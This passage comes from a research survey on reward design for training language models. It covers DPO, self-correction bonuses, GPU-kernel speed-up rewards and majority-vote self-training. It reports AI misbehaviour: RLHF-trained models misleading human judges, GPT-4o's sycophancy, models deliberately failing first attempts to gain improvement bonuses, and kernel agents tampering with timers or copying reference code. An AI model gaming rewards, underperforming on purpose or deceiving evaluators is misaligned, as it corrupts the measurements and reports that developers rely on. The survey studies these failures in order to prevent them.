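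Pipano and colleagues tracked individual answers while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their alternative loss, which strengthens the anchor on any answer that loses probability, avoided this decline but ended with a win rate of 51.0%, so it mostly preserved the starting model's quality.

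In a vision-language experiment reported in *ACPO* (2026), DPO ended with a margin of about 27 between the preferred answer (+2) and the rejected one (−25), so nearly all of the margin came from suppressing the rejected answer. The preferred answer was still more likely than under the reference model, but its likelihood had fallen from an earlier peak.

Where the lost probability goes depends on the model's starting point. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that it can flow to answers outside the pair, particularly ones that were already likely. If the model already tends to make a particular mistake, that mistake could become more likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO reduced performance on math and reasoning. Displacement is risky in these tasks because few answers are correct.

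Similar pairs may not be the only cause. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO step on an isolated pair made the preferred answer more likely, as intended, but also raised the probability of other answers with similar meanings. In a large dataset, this spillover could make another prompt's preferred answer less likely.

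### Learning from weak answers

Training on comparisons can also move a model beyond both answers in a pair. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, even if it can already write something as good as the better one. Its first experiment counted the bold section headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The model could learn from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough.

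Their main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. The Tülu developers' preference data had answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o chose the winners. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took each preferred answer from one small model and each rejected answer from an even smaller one, without using a judge. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

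| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

Some of the gains may have come from skills that the small models already had. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 on the math benchmark MATH, about twice Tülu's 31.2, and Tülu was still well below its teacher after rising to 42.6. Grade-school math gives stronger evidence that a model can surpass its teacher. Llama 3B scored 75.7, slightly below Tülu's 76.0, yet training on its pairs raised Tülu to 81.5. The direction of the preference also mattered in a separate control. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model raised its average on eight benchmarks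 from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the average to 63.2.

The gains grew with the quality gap between the two answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then leveled off. Preferred answers from a model much weaker than Tülu helped less than expected from their quality gap. Pairing answers from Qwen's 72B model with answers from its 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. The probabilities of both answers fell in those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing answers better than Tülu's own.

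They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes/no classifier. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, so what the teachers have in common cancels out, and the remaining difference points partly towards the correct classifier. When the data have more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate. The proof assumes that the teachers are drawn at random, so their mistakes rarely match the student's. Language models, however, learn from much of the same text and may share misconceptions. If the better teacher repeats a misconception more often than the worse one does, training on the comparison will reinforce it.

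### Training on wrong answers only

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, kept only the wrong ones, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO to prefer the less wrong answer in each pair. The tasks had a rough measure of wrongness. One task was to find the shortest path through a network. If that path has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The other tasks were filling three blanks with facts, writing biographies and answering commonsense questions.

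Across several ways of choosing the pairs, training at best made the remaining wrong answers 9.0% less wrong on average, turned 7.0% of answers correct and reduced calibration error by 9.4%. Each task had only about 40 to 60 test questions, but the results still show that a model can move towards correct answers without seeing one in training, presumably because a path of length 8 has more in common with the right solution than a path of length 11.

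The method depends on the judge's ability to tell which of two wrong answers is closer to correct. When Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 compared wrong answers directly, they agreed with the measure of wrongness 49.6% and 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The best approach had a model score each answer and kept only the pairs with the largest score gaps, which raised agreement to as much as 70.9%. Without a measure of wrongness to check against, a developer would not know which of these judging methods to trust.

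### Confident wording and human approval

A model trained on comparisons also learns whatever else sways the judge. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models used in PPO training favored answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality, and that RLHF led models to express too much confidence. If a reward adds one point for stating high confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong, the best policy is to sound certain every time. To encourage honest confidence, the reward must penalize certainty in wrong answers.

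The paper proposes two remedies, both of which reduced calibration error while keeping performance close to that of standard PPO. One adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that the reward model can learn when high confidence fits the quality of the answer. The other adjusts each reward by how far it is above or below a running average of past rewards. Because that average shifts over time, an answer can count as good by being better than the model's recent answers, even if it is false.

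The same problem can arise when people judge the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes per item to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Approval ratings alone would not have revealed this, but the researchers also checked the answers against known solutions.

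### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes in the update was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating is absolute in form because it concerns a single answer, but OpenAI says user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

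OpenAI then based its decision to release the update partly on A/B tests, which compared it with the previous version. A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. The results favored the update, as did most of the standard evaluations. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users liked the new version.

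The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27, OpenAI had decided that the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would still measure what users like, whereas a sycophancy test applies a standard that doesn't depend on whether they prefer the new model to the old one.

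OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had combined several changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. It does show that a new model can win a comparison with its predecessor but still be worse in a way the comparison doesn't measure.

### Attempts to restore a scale

The most direct way to recover the missing scale is to ask annotators for ratings. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Zhilin Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of answers. Reward models trained on either kind of data performed similarly, and a combination of the two did best. Unlike a preference, a rating can record that both answers are bad, but only if the annotator notices.

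*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score single answers, using only preference pairs. The model writes a rubric for the prompt and uses it to score each answer separately, several times. During training, it receives a reward each time it scores the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average score, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average.

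| Reward model, trained on the same data | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 |

PaTaRM did slightly worse on one benchmark and much better on the other. Both benchmarks consist of preference pairs, so neither tests whether a score of 8 means the same thing on two different prompts. The training reward doesn't ensure this either, because adding a point to both answers' scores doesn't change the difference between them. Any fixed meaning has to come from the rubric and from what the model learned earlier.

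Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, removes DPO's need for pairs. DPO compares two answers so that Z cancels. QRPO makes Z computable instead, by replacing each answer's reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's own answers to that prompt that score no higher. For graded rewards, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Each answer then has its own target:

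β ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) = q − β ln Z.

At β = 0.1, an answer at the 90th percentile should become 3.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and one at the 50th percentile should fall to 7% of its original probability. Policy Y from the DPO example would have a high loss if the preferred answer were at the 90th percentile, because that answer's probability should have risen. Two good answers can also both become more likely, whereas DPO always pushes the probability of one of them down.

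On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The lead is modest given the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as learning from absolute rewards, and it accepts single scored answers. But the quantile step makes the signal relative, because it ranks each answer against those of a fixed reference model. If the reference model gives only false dates for the fall of the Berlin Wall, the highest-scoring one still has a quantile of 1, and training aims to make it ten times as likely. The best answer to a question the reference model usually gets right has the same target.

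## Rewarding improvement over an earlier attempt

Sometimes the reward is the improvement over an earlier stage of the same work, such as a first draft, the previous step of a solution, or a program that the model has to speed up. Such a reward can leave the goal of training unchanged, but the conditions for this often don't hold when the model writes the earlier stage itself.

### Progress rewards that leave the goal unchanged

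Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the conditions for *reward shaping*, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Shaping can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its destination. If the trainer adds 3 points for each move towards the destination and nothing for moves away, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so riding in circles forever earns more than arriving. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist did this, circling its starting point at a radius of 20–50 meters.

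The solution is to give every state s a fixed number Φ(s), its *potential*, and to reward each move by the change in potential. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the end state has a potential of zero, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does, so the best policy stays the same. On the bicycle, the learner now loses 3 extra points for moving away from the destination, and loses 2 points overall for moving forward and back.

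The result requires that losing progress lowers the reward by as much as making the same progress raises it, and that the learner can't choose its starting state. The learner must also credit each move with all later rewards as well as its own. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per move, the added reward has to be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the new state. Without this discounting, the result also requires every policy to eventually reach the end state. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling it can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

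Like the group average in GRPO, a potential affects how the model learns but not what it should learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for some algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is.

### When the model writes the first attempt

In training for self-correction, a model answers a question, receives an instruction to look for mistakes, and answers again. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A reward for the final answer plus a bonus for improvement is

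r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁) = (1 + a)r₂ − a r₁.

The minus sign in front of r₁ means that a worse first attempt raises the reward.

| Policy | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Reward, a = 1 | Reward, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both times | 60% | 70% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Fails first on purpose | 0% | 70% | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| Fails first on purpose, then does worse | 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The last policy is worse than the first at both stages but earns more reward. In terms of shaping, the bonus leaves out the gain from no answer to the first attempt, r₁ − 0. Including that gain would cancel the penalty on r₁ and leave (1 + a)r₂. But that reward depends only on the final answer, so a model could earn just as much by answering correctly the first time and keeping its answer. To make a model practice correcting mistakes, developers have to favor correction in some other way without encouraging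 mistakes.

### SCoRe

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) use a bonus with a = 10 in their method, SCoRe. They had found that ordinary training on two attempts improved both attempts but not the difference between them, because the model learned not to change its first answer.

SCoRe trains the model in two stages. Stage 1 rewards only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to what the original model would write. This teaches the model to write second attempts that differ from its first. Stage 2 rewards both attempts for being right and gives the second the bonus for improvement as well.

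| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for first | Reward for second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Kumar and colleagues credit each attempt only with its own reward, so the first attempt gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If they credited both attempts with the sum of the two rewards, the best policy would be to fail the first attempt on purpose.

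This separate credit also means that the bonus only gives second attempts 11 times as much weight, relative to first attempts and the KL penalty. Kumar and colleagues describe it as emphasizing changes from wrong to right and heavily penalizing the reverse, but a right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one whether the first was right or wrong. The first attempt is part of the prompt when the model makes its second, so subtracting 10r₁ works as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged.

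Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and with Gemini 1.0 Pro on the HumanEval programming benchmark.

| | MATH: first | MATH: second | HumanEval: first | HumanEval: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 64.6% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | – | – |
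| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | – | – |
| Training on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | – | – |

First-attempt accuracy rose on MATH and fell by only about two problems on HumanEval, so there is no sign that the model failed first attempts on purpose. On MATH, most of the gain in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The bonus added 1.8 points, or nine problems. Since removing it also removes the extra weight on second attempts, this comparison can't show whether subtracting r₁ matters.

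Such training is less necessary for newer models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that simply asking for a revision now improves results for most of the models and tasks it tested. On SAT questions, revision removed an average of 66% of errors.

### What later work found about first attempts

SCoRe's first training stage doesn't suit every model. When Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, the reward fell to zero. The model rarely changed its answer, so they suspect that the penalty on the first attempt also held back the second. The reward did not collapse when they began by training the model to write two different attempts.

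CoCoS gives the model's two attempts a single reward, r₂ − r₁ + γr₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. With γ = 0, the reward was only the improvement, and the model often made its first attempt worse to increase it. With γ = 1, only the second attempt counted, and the model did not learn to correct itself. CoCoS uses γ = 0.5, which makes the reward r₂ − 0.5r₁.

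This formula still has a minus sign in front of r₁, but a right first attempt can lead to a higher reward because the model can repair few of its wrong programs. After training, Qwen fixed about 20% of its wrong first attempts and kept about 96% of its right ones. If each program is simply right or wrong, then with γ = 0.5 the expected reward is about 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 after a right first attempt and 0.20 after a wrong one. With γ = 0, the values are −0.04 and 0.20, so a wrong first attempt is better. A model that learned to plant errors it could always fix would get a reward of 1 even with γ = 0.5, but training did not produce this behavior. Qwen's accuracy on the programming benchmark MBPP was 45.0% on first attempts and 54.2% on second ones.

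Failing on purpose has also appeared outside programming. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to draw a box around part of an object, such as the handle of a mug, and then revise it. The score is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one. Their improvement reward is

max(0, final score − max(first score, λ × score of an outside model)).

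With λ = 1, an outside score of 0.6 and a final score of 0.7, the model earns a reward of 0.1 for improvement whether its first box scores 0.6 or 0. Without the outside score, the overlap of first boxes collapsed towards zero, even though the model earned a separate reward for its first box.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing the same exploit in their own code. Their method trains a model to answer, argue against its answer, judge that argument and answer again. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct verdict earns 0.4, and a correct final answer earns 1. The final answer earns 2 instead if the first answer and the counterargument's answer were both wrong. A model can therefore earn at most 2.4 whether its first answer is correct or wrong, so it gains nothing by failing first.

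They also retrained SCoRe on two open models. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to at least 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B, so SCoRe's safeguards worked on these models too. But the models did not learn from SCoRe when to keep an answer. The next table shows how often their final answer was right after a challenge from another model or from their own critique.

| | Qwen: was right, challenger wrong | Qwen: was wrong, challenger right | Gemma: was right, challenger wrong | Gemma: was wrong, challenger right |
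|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 84.1% | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 28.9% | 90.2% |
| Abbasloo and Cheng's method | 88.9% | 53.3% | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Abbasloo and Cheng's method made the models much more likely to keep right answers when challenged, but also more likely to keep wrong ones. Overall accuracy under challenge still rose by 12 points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma.

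Training can also leave the first attempt out of the update. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. It begins by sampling several revisions of one shared first attempt and training only on the revisions. All the revisions in a group then have the same r₁, so subtracting the group mean removes it. First attempts improved anyway. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) goes further and rewards only the model's written reflection on its mistake, and only when the retry succeeds.

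*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's earlier answers, mostly failed ones, back into the prompt and rewards the revision for being right. It adds a penalty if the revision spoils a right answer, but no bonus for improvement. The original answers receive ordinary GRPO training, so failing on purpose brings no reward. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4% on six math benchmarks with this method, compared with 59.8% with GRPO and 61.1% with GRPO using twice as many samples per question.

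### Improving on another model's answer

If a separate model writes the answer to beat, the model in training can't make that answer worse. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model before training. During training, they subtract the average reward of those answers from every reward for that prompt.

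The paper argues that subtracting a number from the reward encourages improvement over the starting model and reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But this number is fixed for each prompt, so it is an ordinary baseline and can't correct a reward model that overrates a false answer. In evaluations where GPT-4 judged first and people settled the unclear cases, the method beat standard PPO more often than it lost, by 6 to 28 percentage points on four datasets. Some of this gain probably comes from steadier updates.

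Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, train a reward model to estimate the gap in quality between two answers directly. Their method, PIT, then trains a second model to read an existing answer and write a better one. With W as the preferred answer in a pair and L as the rejected one, the estimated gaps should satisfy

gap(W over L) > gap(W over W) ≈ gap(L over L) > gap(L over W).

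The middle terms keep the reward model from scoring the new answer without regard to the earlier one. A model that based its score only on the new answer could correctly rank "W over L" above "L over W", but it would give "W over L" and "W over W" the same score. Wang and colleagues found that this training worked better than subtracting two separate scores.

The choice of existing answers also matters. PIT first learns to improve answers from the preference dataset, then answers from a model already trained with RLHF. Without the first round, PIT could not improve the trained model's answers, which were already better than those in the dataset. Without the second round, it also failed to improve them, because it had not been trained on answers of that kind.

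### Progress within a solution

Setlur and colleagues apply the idea to single reasoning steps in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). They reward a step by how much it changes the chance that another model, called the prover, would reach the right answer from that point. Suppose the prover's chance is 40% at the start, 70% after one step, 50% after a mistaken second step and 100% after a third step that gives the right answer. The rewards are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5, which add up to 0.6.

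For a fixed prover, the total reward is always the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting chance of success, so a detour earns nothing extra. If the trainer ignored negative step rewards, the same solution would earn 0.8, and the model could gain by making mistakes and fixing them, as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

Setlur and colleagues' training method doesn't fully keep this guarantee. It credits each step with the final result and the step's own progress, but not with the progress of later steps. A step can therefore become more probable because it helps the prover, even if the model can't build on it. The prover also can't be too strong or too weak. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad.

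### Speed-ups over a baseline program

GPU kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors, seem well suited to a reward for improvement. The usual score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program, provided both give the same output. The reference program is fixed, so the model can't slow it down, but the model may be able to tamper with the timing.

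Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model on such speed-ups. The model learned to create additional streams, which are separate queues of work on the processor. These distorted the timing and produced a reported 18-fold speed-up with no change in actual performance. The researchers then strengthened their reward and training procedures, and report a median speed-up of 1.42 times and an average of 3.12 times over 250 tasks.

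*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found similar behavior in agents that optimize kernels. Some hid work on streams that the timer didn't wait for, replaced the timing functions, or did calculations at lower precision than the task required. The benchmark now checks for tampering and runs each program in an isolated process.

A model can also submit a copy of the reference program. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists this among six kinds of reward hacking, along with kernels whose output the program never uses and optimized code that never runs. A copy is no faster than the reference, but it is certain to be correct. According to *Kevin* (2025), this matters most when a task is too hard for the model, because copies may be the only answers in a group that receive any reward. Normalizing the advantages then strongly reinforces them, as it does any rare success.

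The *Kevin* developers switched to a stronger model, which then optimized only the simple operations and left the expensive ones to the standard library. So they gave zero reward to any answer that called the library's functions.

A reward based on raw running time would also encourage the timing tricks, so dividing by a reference time doesn't cause them. For any one task, the division doesn't change which program scores best. Copying, however, depends on the reference program, which gives the model a ready-made answer that passes every correctness test.

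## Using the model's own majority answer as the standard

When nobody knows the answers to a set of questions, a trainer can ask the model each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. The model is then rewarded for matching that answer, as it would be with an ordinary reference answer, but this reference comes from the model itself and can change after every update.

### How the method works

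Zuo and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because it trains a model on the same unlabeled questions it then has to answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed a nearly identical method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), and also used it on ordinary training sets. R-Zero, a self-play method in the next section, applies it to questions that a model writes. In each round, the trainer

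1. samples a group of answers to each question (32 in SRT),
2. takes the most common final answer as the *pseudo-label*,
3. gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest,
4. updates the model and starts again with fresh answers from the new version.

The method needs almost no extra computation, since GRPO and RLOO already sample a group of answers. It works when the majority is right more often than a single answer. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 31 answers is right 87% of the time. When many answers are possible, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

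In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four models on competition math problems and tested them on six other math benchmarks. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Before training | Majority labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 30.1 |

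Majority labels produced 58–74% of the gain from true labels. The stated aim of these experiments was to find each run's best checkpoint, so the scores don't reflect what happened to the models later.

### Why more samples can make an error more certain

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides errors in majority labels into two kinds. In the first, the *population majority*, the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples, is wrong. In the second, *sampling variation* makes the majority answer in a limited sample differ from the population majority.

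For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the sample's majority differs from the population majority. The chance of a wrong label is then

U = B + (1 − 2B) × V,

which is V when the population majority is right and 1 − V when it is wrong.

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time. The majority of 31 samples is right only if at least 16 of them are right, which has a probability of

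Σ C(31, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6³¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 31, = 12.8%.

| Number of samples | Chance of a right label (V) | Chance of a wrong label (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 31 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 301 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Taking more samples removes the sampling variation, but on this question only that variation produced right labels. If the model were right 60% of the time, the last two columns would be swapped. A trainer can't tell from the votes which case applies, because both produce a 60–40 split.

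Training makes the problem worse. When each label is the majority answer from 31 samples, about seven labels push the model towards the wrong answer for every one that pushes it towards the right one. Once the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 99% of the time.

Since the first kind of error is generally impossible to detect without outside information, Wang, Wang and colleagues designed a method to limit only the second. It uses a form of DPO to train the model to prefer answers that match the pseudo-label, with more cautious updates when the vote is close. The method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but it still reinforces wrong answers that win by a large majority.

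### Training runs that collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems, with 16 questions per step, and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. With each training set, SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy. With two of the sets, SRT did about as well as training with true labels. The third set, DAPO, is a harder collection of 17,398 problems. There, SRT did about as well as training with true labels at first, but its accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true labels continued to improve accuracy.

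After 1,200 steps, the model was answering every question with a few incoherent tokens followed by the final answer "1". Its reward had jumped just as its accuracy fell, because every answer now agreed with the majority. The reward is highest when the model always gives the same answer to a question, right or wrong, and giving one answer to all questions is an easy way to do that. The trainers used only a very weak KL penalty (0.001), and the divergence from the starting model rose sharply at the collapse.

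Collapse came sooner on harder questions. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and its final performance was close to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with true labels. They could select these questions without knowing any answers, by keeping those on which the largest share of the model's answers agreed. The average reward quickly settled at about 0.9, so training may have been stable partly because the model had nothing left to learn.

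Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for up to 240 passes on a set of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students. The model started with an accuracy of 0.8%, and almost all its majority labels were wrong throughout. Agreement among its answers still rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Since there was little accuracy to lose, the more important result is that the model went from giving scattered wrong answers to giving the same wrong answers nearly every time.

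That model was an extreme case. Across five models and six benchmarks, TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. These scores come from the end of each run, so they include any late decline. Both models that started below 1% on AIME 2025 collapsed with every method tested. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started much higher on multiple-choice math questions but still fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, perhaps because a model can easily make its answers match by favoring one letter.

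Agreement can also rise without a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems, once with majority labels and once with true ones. Agreement rose much faster with majority labels, and accuracy leveled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit. Training with majority labels (TTRL) raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training with true labels reached 62.7%, but that figure probably includes some memorization because the model was trained on the test's own answers.

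### Keeping the labels fixed

To keep the standard fixed, Shafayat and colleagues recorded the original model's majority answer to every DAPO question before training and used these answers as labels throughout. Training remained stable, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's.

A stored label is an absolute signal, though often a wrong one. If the stored label for a question is 42, a model that always answers "1" gets no reward for it. If the labels were instead recomputed from the model's current majority answer, the same model would get full reward on every question. Keeping the labels fixed therefore removes the reward for consistency alone, but doesn't correct labels that were wrong from the start.

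### Removing or outvoting the wrong labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse by masking them (giving them a weight of zero). They trained the three Qwen3 models for two passes through DAPO, with 64 questions per step and no KL penalty. With ordinary majority labels, accuracy rose and then fell rapidly, and the share of correct labels was already shrinking before the fall. With the wrong labels masked, accuracy stayed stable. They saw the same pattern with Phi-4-mini and on logic puzzles. The experiment showed that wrong labels are the main cause of the collapse, but masking isn't a practical remedy because the trainer needs the true answers to find them.

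Some wrong labels did more damage than others. When the researchers could correct only a limited number, fixing wrong labels at random didn't prevent the collapse, but fixing those with the largest effect on the advantages mostly did. For example, if three of eight answers are right and the other five share one error, majority labels exactly reverse the true advantages. If all eight are wrong, true labels would produce no update, so correcting the label only removes a wrong update.

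A trainer can't calculate this difference without knowing the true answer, so a method called CARE uses small classifiers to predict it. CARE obtains true answers for 20% of the questions, keeps the majority labels that look reliable and discards the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model then averaged 43.6, close to the 44.6 it reached with true labels for every question.

Another way to bring in outside information is to check answers with a tool. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn the reasoning behind each answer into a short Python program and run it. If the program's result matches the answer, that answer gets extra votes. In the *TRUER* example, 18 of 32 answers share an error and ten are right. If six of the right answers and none of the wrong ones pass the check, and each verified answer counts as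 three votes, the right answer wins by 22 votes to 18.

For five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, this raised TTRL's average score on three math benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.9 points. The gains were larger on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easier MATH-500. The check is better at catching calculation errors than misread questions, because a program based on a misreading can reproduce the same wrong answer.

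### Why wrong labels can still push a model in the right direction

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong labels can be almost harmless, although the evidence so far suggests they are dangerous. Training adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions and applies them to parameters that all the questions share. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The harm therefore depends on whether many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

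They sampled answers to math questions from five models and calculated the updates those answers would produce with true labels and with majority labels. The table shows the cosine between updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Even two updates from true labels differ when they come from different questions, so the first column shows the best agreement we could reasonably expect.

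| Model | True vs. true labels | Majority vs. true labels | Corrected for sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

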